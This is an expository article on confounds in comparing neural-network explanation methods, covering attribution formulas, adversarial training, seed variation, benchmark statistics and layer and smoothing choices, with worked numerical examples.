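# Confounds in comparing explanation methods across attacks, models and training

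## What is being compared when explanation methods are tested?

An explanation method is a procedure that describes why a trained neural network gave a particular output. A network that classifies photographs turns pixel values into one score per class through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the millions of numbers (the weights) that govern this arithmetic, but nobody can read the reason for a decision off the weights. Over the past decade or so, researchers have proposed dozens of methods that condense the computation into something a person can look at, and have scored them against each other in many studies. The methods frequently disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites work by Krishna and colleagues on six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation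 of 1 means that both explanations put the features in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

Most of these methods are attribution methods, which give each input feature (a pixel, a patch of pixels or a word) a number for its importance to one output of the model. The full set of numbers for one input is called an attribution map. The model computes an output $f(x)$ from features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and the map is a list $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$. The output is usually a logit, the model's raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. For images, software normally draws the map as a heatmap over the photograph.

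### One attribution by hand

Suppose a model computes $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$ from three inputs. At $x = (1, 2, 5)$, the output is $3 - 4 + 5 = 4$. Which of the three inputs mattered most?

The slopes are $(3, -2, 1)$, so $x_1$ matters most by this measure, since a small change in it moves the output furthest. Multiplying each slope by its input value gives $(3, -4, 5)$, which ranks $x_3$ first and $x_1$ last by absolute size. These products add up to the output, 4, because they measure each input's contribution compared with an input of zeros. The input used for comparison is called the baseline, and its values stand for "feature absent". With a baseline of $(1, 1, 1)$, where the output is 2, the contributions become $(0, -2, 4)$. These add up to 2, the difference between the two outputs, and $x_1$ contributes nothing because its value equals the baseline's.

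These maps are all correct, but they measure different things about a model simple enough for anyone to understand completely. The same choice of what to measure arises with a deep network, whose slopes also change from one input to the next.

### How the main families compute a map

Gradient methods apply slopes to networks. The gradient lists the slope of the output with respect to each input feature, and one backward pass through the layers computes it. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justified using the gradient on the grounds that, close to a given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. They took absolute values, so their map shows how strongly each pixel influences the output but not in which direction. Input×Gradient multiplies each slope by the pixel value, as in the second calculation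 above.

Both methods fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x = 1$. The slope at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, and the only input there is gets no credit. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

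$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, but a different path between the same endpoints can split that total differently between features. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that satisfies symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove uniqueness from different sets of axioms, after noting that others had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

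Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) proposed reducing this by averaging the gradients of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Two studies can both report using "SmoothGrad" but compute different things, because the original method averages signed gradients, whereas the formula in Sarpong and Commey's survey averages their absolute values. If a pixel's gradient is $+1$ in half of the copies and $-1$ in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1.

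Activation maps work from inside the network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the grids $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. The method averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions of a grid to get one weight for each filter, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps only the positive part:

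$$\text{map} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The method produces a coarse heatmap and enlarges it to the size of the photograph. The heatmap leaves out evidence against the class and depends on which layer the user picks.

Relevance propagation starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer. Under the most common rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a neuron $k$ with relevance $r_k$ passes it down to the neurons $j$ below in proportion to what each one supplied:

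$$r_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\theta_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'}\theta_{j'k}}\, r_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$, $\theta_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by numbers near zero. In a ReLU network without bias terms, this rule gives the same map as Input×Gradient. Guided Backpropagation also changes the backward pass, by setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function but are wired differently inside.

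Perturbation methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. They hide parts of the input, run the network again and record how the output changes. LIME hides random subsets of features and fits a small linear model to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the original; the fitted coefficients are the attributions. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It switches features from their baseline to their actual values one at a time, records the change in output at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. With 20 features, the exact calculation takes about a million combinations, so in practice a variant called KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample. RISE applies thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible.

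Applied to the linear model above, the methods give four different maps:

| Method | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_2 = 2$ | $x_3 = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient; SmoothGrad (signed) | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Input×Gradient; LRP; Integrated Gradients and SHAP with baseline (0, 0, 0) | 3 | −4 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients and SHAP with baseline (1, 1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| RISE, with each input set to zero half of the time | 3.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

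RISE gives $x_2$ a score of zero, although $x_2$ lowers the output by 4, because each RISE score also includes part of the other inputs' contributions. Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree here once their baselines match because the model is linear, but they can differ on nonlinear functions. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of zeros, Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation gives each input one half.

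Feature visualisation explains a unit inside the network, or a whole class, rather than a single prediction. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to raise one class score, with a penalty on large pixel values. The resulting image showed what the network responds to for that class.

### Adversarial training and three kinds of attack

Researchers also compare explanations between networks that they trained in different ways, and adversarial training is the contrast that comes up most in this literature. A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training builds such changes into the learning process, which Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, write as

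$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the inner part searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes the network's error $\mathcal{L}$. The set $\Delta$ limits the search, for instance by capping the change to any one pixel. The outer part then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the perturbed images. Small perturbations change the predictions of the resulting adversarially trained model less than those of a standard model, which is trained on unaltered data.

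An attack on the prediction runs the inner search on a finished network: the attacker changes the image slightly and the predicted class flips.

An attack on the explanation also alters the image slightly, but it changes the attribution map and leaves the predicted class the same. Sarpong and Commey credit Dombrowski and colleagues with a geometric account of why this is possible. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions, and within each region the output is linear and the gradient is constant. A small step across a border between regions barely changes the output, but it changes the gradient.

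Some attacks change the model instead of the image. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate on real data while its LIME and KernelSHAP explanations look harmless. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs with some features replaced, so a model's builder can make it give unbiased outputs on exactly those inputs.

Nielsen and colleagues want an explanation map to change when an attack changes the model's decision, and to stay the same when a perturbation leaves the decision unchanged. Calling an explanation "robust" without naming the attack can therefore mislead readers.

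### Three things called quality

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. One measure of it is infidelity, which tests whether the map predicts the effect of a perturbation $I$:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

A lower score is better. In the linear example, if $x_3$ is reduced by 1, the output falls by 1. The slopes $(3, -2, 1)$ predict this exactly, while the contributions $(3, -4, 5)$ predict a fall of 5, a squared error of 16. If the tester instead sets $x_3$ to zero and takes its attribution as the predicted fall, the output falls by 5, so the contributions are exactly right and the slopes have the squared error of 16. The choice of test can therefore determine which of two correct maps scores better. Deletion tests, which remove features in order of attributed importance and record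 the change in output, are another common measure of faithfulness.

Agreement with human expectation, often called plausibility, is a separate matter. A localisation score, for example, measures how much of the map falls on the object in the picture, but a network may rely on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also marked pixels on the leaf, and the leaf may well have helped the network. Nielsen and colleagues point out that judging heatmaps by eye can also mislead, because methods that multiply by the input can let the picture itself show through, making the map look sensible for reasons unrelated to the network.

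Stability is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, measures faithfulness with infidelity and robustness with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map that any perturbation within a fixed radius can cause. A method that returned the same map for every input would get a perfect max-sensitivity score but explain nothing. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) accordingly pairs stability, there called continuity, with contrastivity, which requires the explanation to differ when the output does.

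### What a score depends on

Any number in a comparison of explanation methods is the joint product of several choices:

$$\text{score} = S(\text{method, architecture, training, seed, data, attack, metric})$$

- Method: the formula together with its settings, such as the baseline, the noise level, the layer or the number of masks.
- Architecture: how the network's layers fit together.
- Training: standard or adversarial, along with ordinary choices such as how long to train.
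- Seed: the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Two seeds give two different networks from one recipe.
- Data: the examples that the network learned from, and the examples that the researcher explains.
- Attack: none, or one of the three kinds above at a stated strength.
- Metric: the measure of faithfulness, plausibility or stability, with its own settings.

Showing that one method beats another requires two scores that differ only in the first entry, the method. A confound is a factor that varies together with the one under study and could account for the observed difference. For example, on the linear model, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the map $(3, -4, 5)$, while SHAP with a baseline of ones gives $(0, -2, 4)$. The baseline causes this entire difference, since the two methods give identical maps when their baselines are equal.

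Nobody can do that check by hand in a deep network. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished between artefacts from altering the image, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method, so they turned to axioms. The difficulty remains. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that current definitions of attributional robustness largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, and they call for a metric that reveals the weaknesses of the attribution method rather than those of the network.

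## How can a study isolate the effect of one factor?

The most direct way to learn what one factor does to a score is to change that factor and keep everything else the same. A researcher trains two networks with the same architecture, data, seed and number of training steps, but trains only one of them adversarially. She then explains the same images with the same method and scores the maps with the same metric. The effect of the training is

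$$\text{effect} = S(\text{adversarial}, \text{rest}) - S(\text{standard}, \text{rest})$$

*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) describes this design in causal terms. It treats training settings such as the activation function, initialisation and training budget as interventions, and measures how much each one changes the explanation and the prediction for a given input.

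The result applies to the values that the researcher kept fixed, and might differ for another method or architecture. Changing some factors also changes others. For example, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so an adversarially trained network and a standard one usually differ in accuracy too. A researcher who wants to measure the total effect of adversarial training doesn't need to correct for this, because the loss of accuracy is part of that effect. A researcher who wants to compare explanations at equal accuracy could stop training the standard network early, but then the two networks would differ in training length.

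### Crossing methods with models

A crossed design tests every method on every model. Take these invented scores, where higher is better:

| | Standard model | Adversarially trained model | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Grad-CAM | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| Average | 51 | 61 | 10 |

The bottom row suggests that adversarial training improves explanations by 10 points, but neither method gains 10 points. The gradient method gains 20 and Grad-CAM gains nothing. When the effect of one factor depends on the value of another, the factors interact, and the size of the interaction is the difference between the two gains:

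$$(60 - 40) - (62 - 62) = 20$$

Averaging over the models also hides how much the gap between the methods depends on the model. Grad-CAM leads by 12 points on average, but by 22 on the standard model and 2 on the adversarially trained one. A study that tested the gradient method only on the adversarially trained model and Grad-CAM only on the standard model would compare 60 with 62 and miss both the 22-point lead and the effect of training on it.

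Interactions of this size do occur. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods on eight image networks: one convolutional network (ResNet-50) and seven transformers, which cut the image into patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. They used two localisation scores. In the Pointing Game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lands in the box around the object. The other score is the share of the map's total attribution that falls within the object's exact outline. Here are two of the methods on two of the networks:

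| Score and method | ResNet-50 | EfficientViT-B2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game, Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.55 | −0.43 |
| Pointing Game, SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| Share within outline, Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.27 | −0.31 |
| Share within outline, SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.45 | −0.01 |

The interaction is more credible because it appears on both scores, since a score with a ceiling can create an interaction by itself. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods reach at least 0.92 in the Pointing Game, because the box usually covers a large central part of the image. When methods all score near the maximum on one network, their scores can differ substantially only on the others. The share within the outline has no such ceiling in practice. Grad-CAM has perfect Pointing Game scores on three of the transformers, but its shares there are between 0.51 and 0.60.

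The cause of Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT is harder to identify. Nishankar and colleagues suspect the network's linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention. But the eight networks they compare range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and they acknowledge that their study does not separate architecture from size. They also downloaded the networks already trained, so the training recipes may differ. Only two of the networks use linear attention, and Grad-CAM scores 0.70 on one and 0.55 on the other in the Pointing Game.

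### Images, models and the unit of replication

A study can isolate the effect of one factor by training matched pairs of models. The two networks in a pair share architecture, size, data and seed, and differ only in the factor under study. The researcher records the difference in score within each pair and repeats this with new pairs. Effects common to both networks cancel out in the difference.

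Suppose a study scores 2,000 images on five such pairs of networks. The 10,000 resulting differences give a very precise estimate of the gain for those ten networks, but they provide only five tests of a claim about what adversarial training does to networks in general. The unit of replication, which is what a study must repeat to test its claim, is the pair of networks in this case.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let the true gain vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and let the gain on single images vary around its pair's average with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the image-level deviations are independent, the standard error of the average gain over $J$ pairs and $n$ images is

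$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{pair}}^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{Jn}} = \sqrt{\frac{25}{5} + \frac{400}{10{,}000}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

Treating all 10,000 differences as independent tests would give a standard error of about 0.2 points, when the correct figure is 2.2. Using ten times as many images would leave it at 2.2, but doubling the number of pairs would lower it to 1.6. With five pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points in each direction, so a measured gain of 5 points would be compatible with no gain.

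Nishankar and colleagues take the network as the unit in their significance tests. They rank the $k = 11$ methods that run on all $N = 8$ networks, average each method's ranks, and require a minimum gap before they call two methods different:

$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}} \approx 3.22\sqrt{\frac{132}{48}} \approx 5.34 \text{ ranks}$$

The constant $q$ depends on the number of methods and the significance level. The study used 1,000 images, but the formula does not include the number of images. The required gap is about half the scale, so the test can separate the top method from the lowest-ranked ones but can separate few other pairs. In the Pointing Game, for example, it separates SmoothGrad from the plain gradient and Input×Gradient. Halving the gap would require 32 networks.

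Tests on images and tests on networks can give very different results, as one of their faithfulness metrics shows. Faithfulness correlation measures whether removing pixels with high attributions changes the output more than removing others. Scores for single images have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so an average over 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.007. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, averages 0.085 on EfficientViT-B1 and −0.041 on PVT-v2, another transformer. In a test over images, the first average would be far above zero and the second far below it. Across the eight networks, there is no evidence that any method beats the others on this metric ($p = 0.57$). More images make the average for each network more precise, but a study of nine methods on twelve networks still has a sample of only twelve networks.

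### Seed variation as the yardstick

Changing only the seed can change a network's explanations, so any claimed effect of training or architecture has to be larger than the variation between seeds. In the invented example, suppose five standard models with different seeds score 34, 38, 40, 42 and 46 with the gradient method. Their standard deviation is about 4.5, so the 20-point gain from adversarial training is well outside this variation, but a single network's gain from 40 to 43 would not show that a training recipe had an effect. When a study compares two methods on the same networks, it should measure how much the gap between their scores varies from seed to seed. The gap can vary less than the scores themselves, because both scores may rise and fall together.

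Many models can solve the same dataset equally well but decide in different ways, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) contains the fullest measurement of seed variation among these studies. Müller, Toborek and colleagues trained 20 networks on a news classification dataset and 100 on each of three small tabular datasets. The networks for each dataset saw the same examples in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The researchers kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best one, and the output probabilities of these networks were also nearly indistinguishable. They then applied five explanation methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME.

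First they had to make sure that noise from the methods themselves could not be mistaken for a difference between seeds, since SmoothGrad, KernelSHAP and LIME all draw random samples. They ran each of these ten times on the same network and input, and checked how many samples it took for the maps to stabilize. Across all methods and datasets, some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples as others. The defaults in a popular software library, 25 samples for KernelSHAP and 50 for LIME, were too low for many of the networks.

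Using larger samples, they compared maps of the same input from different networks with four distance measures. Two count the top features the maps share, either considering or ignoring their signs, and two use Euclidean distance on the signed or absolute scores. Disagreement over the top features was high and variable in nearly every case. Gradient methods looked more consistent under Euclidean distance on the tabular data, so the amount of seed variation depends on the measure as well as the method.

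Müller and colleagues also ranked the ten possible pairs of methods from most to least similar for each network, then correlated these rankings between networks. If the choice of seed made no difference, every correlation would be 1.

| Dataset | Networks kept | Mean accuracy | Correlation, by top features | Correlation, by Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (text) | 20 | 0.91 | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 0.77 ± 0.29 |
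| Dry Bean | 99 | 0.89 | 0.65 ± 0.26 | 0.69 ± 0.15 |
| Breast Cancer | 100 | 0.95 | 0.66 ± 0.31 | 0.94 ± 0.12 |
| Ionosphere | 51 | 0.86 | 0.63 ± 0.28 | 0.95 ± 0.11 |

These averages probably overstate the agreement because they leave out every correlation that was not statistically significant. With ten items to rank, a correlation must be about 0.5 or larger in absolute size to be significant. So even which of two pairs of methods agrees more can depend on the initial weights, which is an interaction between method and seed.

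Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, took a different approach. They trained networks that differed only in seed, data order or dropout (the random switching-off of neurons during training), and then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks a given map came from. If the classifier is right with frequency $M$, the consistency of the pair is

$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

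so guessing gives 1 and perfect identification gives 0. Consistency averaged 0.33 for SHAP maps of DenseNet-121, a network they trained on chest X-rays, and 0.17 for its Integrated Gradients maps. A ResNet18 trained on handwritten digits had a consistency of 0, although its accuracy was above 99% with every seed. Support vector machines, an older type of model whose training has a single best solution, reached 0.94.

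Maps can score 0 even when they are nearly identical. If one network always gave a corner pixel a slightly higher attribution than the other, the classifier could identify every map even if the rest of each pair matched exactly. The measure detects systematic differences but not their size, so the spread of the score itself is a more useful yardstick. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses four attribution methods to separate the effects of initialisation, training batch order and dropout, and likewise concludes that models with similar performance may rely on different features.

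An earlier dispute about text classifiers involved the same baseline. An attention layer gives each word a weight and passes on the weighted sum. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against treating these weights as an explanation, because very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this work lacked a baseline for how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. They trained eight models with different seeds. For sentences from film reviews, the weights barely changed with the seed, so a very different set of weights would be a meaningful finding. For hospital records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between seeds, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had found there were less impressive. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019)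 also reports unstable attention, most of all on the diabetes records.

### Uninformative controls and frozen parts

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the networks needed attention at all by retraining each one with equal weights for every word and comparing F1 scores, a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On two news datasets it fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped both from the rest of the study because attention weights can hardly explain decisions that do not need them.

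For attribution maps, the equivalent control is a random map. It shows what a map with no information scores on a metric, which is often well above zero. In the Nishankar benchmark, a random point scores 0.61 in the Pointing Game, so Grad-CAM's 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 is slightly worse than chance. A random map puts 0.18 of its attribution within the object's outline. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) included three dummy methods alongside nine real ones to check how reliably 14 metrics rank methods. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a benchmark on satellite and aerial images, the random baseline got the highest score on one metric for every dataset, averaging 0.97, so a high score on that metric doesn't indicate a good explanation.

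A random map can also be too easy to beat. Nishankar and colleagues point out that almost any compact, centred map does well in the Pointing Game, because most objects are near the centre. A fixed dot in the middle of every image would therefore be a stricter control.

A study can also narrow down a cause by freezing one part of a network and retraining the rest. Wiegreffe and Pinter saved the attention weights of a trained network that reads words in context, then used them as fixed weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, the simpler network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.753 with the saved ones. They also trained an adversary, a network with nearly the same predictions as the original but attention weights as different as possible. The simpler network scored only 0.503 with the adversary's weights.

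Only the source of the weights changed, so the gaps must come from the weights. The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. This design cannot detect whether the first network made its own decisions in some other way. The result also varies by dataset. For anaemia records, the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931). In image networks, researchers apply the same idea by freezing the layers that extract features and retraining only the classifier on top.

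### Choosing images, averaging ranks and tuning

Two networks' explanation maps of the same image are hard to compare if one network classified the image as a cat and the other as a dog. A study can avoid this by keeping only the images that every network classifies correctly. Müller and colleagues used a looser filter and compared two networks on the inputs where both made the same prediction, correct or not.

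Filters like these restrict the comparison to easier images, and the weakest network largely determines which ones remain. If a standard model classifies 76% of the images correctly and an adversarially trained one 50%, at least half of the images drop out, and these may be the ones on which the explanations differ most. Adding a weaker third network would then change the results for the first two. Nishankar and colleagues avoided this by keeping all 1,000 images and explaining whichever class each network predicted, but then some maps of the same image explain different classes. Reporting results with and without the filter would show whether it affects them.

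Averaging over metrics raises a similar problem. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, one of the largest crossed benchmarks. LATEC covers 17 methods, 20 metrics and three types of data (images, 3D volumes and point clouds), with three datasets and three architectures for each type. Its 7,560 combinations come from 27 trained networks. For each metric, the study combined scores over datasets and architectures and ranked the methods. It then averaged each method's ranks over the metrics for a criterion such as robustness.

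Averaging a method's ranks can hide disagreement between metrics. On images, two of the six robustness metrics ranked Integrated Gradients first, and the other four ranked it between 11th and 13th. Its average rank of 8.3 is not close to any of the six. Klein and colleagues therefore report the standard deviation of the ranks next to the average. For Occlusion, Input×Gradient and two other methods, the metrics agreed significantly more than random rankings in only about 27% of cases.

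Average ranks also depend on which metrics a study includes. Three of the six robustness metrics are versions of relative stability, and their rankings of the 17 methods on images never differ by more than one place, so nearly identical rankings make up half of the average. Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, ranks first on all three. Its average rank of 4.2 is 1.3 places ahead of the runner-up, but its lead shrinks to 0.6 places if the three metrics count as one. Ranks also ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.4.

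Tuning a method on the data used to report its results gives it an advantage. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) introduces a method that learns to optimise the insertion and deletion scores also used to evaluate it. The method was trained on 10,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, after removing any that overlapped with the 1,000 test images. This prevents it from memorising the test images, but it still has an advantage over rivals such as Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients, which were not trained to optimise those scores. The comparison shows that the method optimises the scores well. Testing whether it describes the networks more accurately would require a metric that it was not trained on.

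The metrics can be tuned too. *VARSHAP* (2025) compares a new method with existing ones in a framework modelled on LATEC, and fine-tunes the metric settings "to ensure an appropriate distribution of scores". The new method and KernelSHAP ranked highest, and two of the new method's settings did especially well. Testing several versions of one's own method gives it more chances to rank first. Klein and colleagues chose the settings of their methods by eye for each dataset, to keep the metrics out of the decision, though this may favour settings whose maps look sensible to people. They tested other settings for the five best methods and found the rankings stable. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the test set to decide when to stop training their adversaries for the film-review sentences. It is safest to choose all settings on separate images, and on separate networks if the claim is about networks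 in general.

### Do rankings carry over between architectures?

The two large benchmarks seem to disagree about whether rankings of explanation methods carry over between architectures. Klein and colleagues conclude that they generally do, with exceptions for LRP and the family of methods around Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that they do not. In their study, the correlation between rankings averages 0.35 across pairs of networks (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48) and drops to 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

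The two benchmarks may conflict largely because they measured different things. Klein and colleagues scored faithfulness, robustness and complexity on two convolutional networks and one plain transformer for images. The other benchmark's correlation of 0.35 comes from the Pointing Game, and its networks include newer types of transformer. The ceiling on ResNet-50 probably lowers that correlation too, because tiny differences decide the order of the eight methods that score above 0.92. In both benchmarks, Grad-CAM and its relatives are unusually sensitive to the architecture, and this is the finding I expect to hold up.

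Neither benchmark tests every method on every network. The attention-based methods run only on transformers, so their average ranks in LATEC reflect transformers alone, while the other methods' ranks also include convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues could run their two attention-based methods on only one of the eight networks, and left both out of the significance tests. Both benchmarks also use a single trained network for each combination of architecture and dataset. Without several seeds per architecture, neither can separate the effect of architecture from variation between training runs of the same architecture.

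## Are the explanation methods compared on equal terms?

Many comparisons of explanation methods change more than the method. Researchers usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and gradient maps at the input pixels, so comparing the two methods also means comparing two layers. Grad-CAM's task is easier because it explains only the short stretch of network after that layer, while a gradient map has to account for the whole network. Grad-CAM also starts from feature maps in which earlier layers have already picked out parts of objects.

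Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, separated the method from the layer by cutting each network in two:

$$f = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}$$

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) split each network in two, treated the first part, $f_{\text{pre}}$, as preprocessing, and applied every explanation method to the second part. Moving the cut changes the layer for all methods at once. The paper used two networks, and a study by the same group a year later extended the argument to seven convolutional networks.

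For the scoring, they arranged four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and explained the score for one of the classes. The localisation score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct quarter, so an evenly spread map gets 0.25. The results at the two ends of the network were roughly as follows:

| Method | At the input | At the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
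| Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient | Poor | Good |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good |
| LRP, in the main configuration | Good | Good |
| RISE | Poor | Poor |

Grad-CAM clearly outperforms Integrated Gradients in the usual comparison, which takes Integrated Gradients from the first column and Grad-CAM from the second, but it has no clear advantage when both methods are compared within the same column.

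For some networks, simple algebra predicts the tie. A ResNet averages each of its final feature maps $A^k$ over all $Z$ positions and then takes a weighted sum, with weights $w_k$ for the class. The gradient with respect to every position of $A^k$ is therefore $w_k/Z$. Grad-CAM averages these identical values and gets $w_k/Z$ again. At position $(i,j)$, Grad-CAM, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros all give

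$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

except that Grad-CAM then discards the negative values. The plain gradient is the same at every position, so it cannot point to any part of the image. Networks such as VGG19 have several layers after the last convolution, and there the tie is a genuine empirical result.

The tie doesn't make the final layer the right place to compute a map, because a map from that layer leaves most of the network unexplained. A map from the input covers the whole network but is often too noisy to read. Rao and colleagues leave the choice of layer to the user.

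### Resolution and smoothing

Maps from different layers also differ in resolution. When a ResNet processes a grid image 448 pixels wide, its last feature maps have 14 by 14 positions. Interpolation stretches each position over a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so the map is smooth whichever explanation method is used.

Rao and colleagues gave the input-level maps a similar advantage by blurring them. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients at the input, blurred with a filter 257 pixels wide, outscored Grad-CAM at the final layer. Blurring also made the two methods more likely to succeed and fail on the same images. With a 129-pixel filter, the rank correlation between their localisation scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19, and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152.

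An invented example shows how blurring can raise a localisation score. Suppose the correct quarter contains the attributions $(3, -1, 3, -1)$ and the rest of the image contains $(2, -2, 2, -2)$. The score counts only positive values, so it is $6/(6+4) = 0.6$. Replacing each neighbouring pair with its average changes the correct quarter to $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and the rest to zero, which gives a perfect score of 1. The score rises because the noise outside the correct quarter cancels out, even though the blurred map contains less information than the original.

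Blurring helps only some combinations of method and network. It improved Input×Gradient on VGG19 but barely on ResNet152. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation was the cause, because this type of layer recentres the numbers passing through a network and so scrambles the signs that blurring relies on. They tested a VGG19 with batch normalisation and again found no systematic improvement. This supports their explanation, though the difference between the two trained VGG19 networks could also come from variation between training runs.

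Smoothing can also hide differences between models. In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen compared SmoothGrad maps of a standard ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps of an adversarially trained one. As they increased the number of noisy copies they averaged over, the similarity between the maps rose by a factor of up to 1.4, although the networks had not changed. Guided Backpropagation had a similar effect, raising the average similarity from 0.239 to 0.377. A researcher who smooths only the standard model's maps could conclude that adversarial training makes little difference to explanations.

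### Settings that change the result

Bansal and colleagues also measured how much ordinary settings matter. They varied one setting of one method at a time, using 1,735 images that two standard and two adversarially trained networks all classified correctly.

The simplest case is occlusion, which hides one square patch of the image at a time. On a picture of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because hiding a small piece of the ball hardly affected the score. On a ball 19 pixels wide, large patches marked an area bigger than the ball. No single patch size suits both pictures, and in practice the user doesn't know the relevant object's size in advance. Changing the patch width by one pixel barely altered the maps, but it made localisation scores vary by about 10% of their mean on the standard networks.

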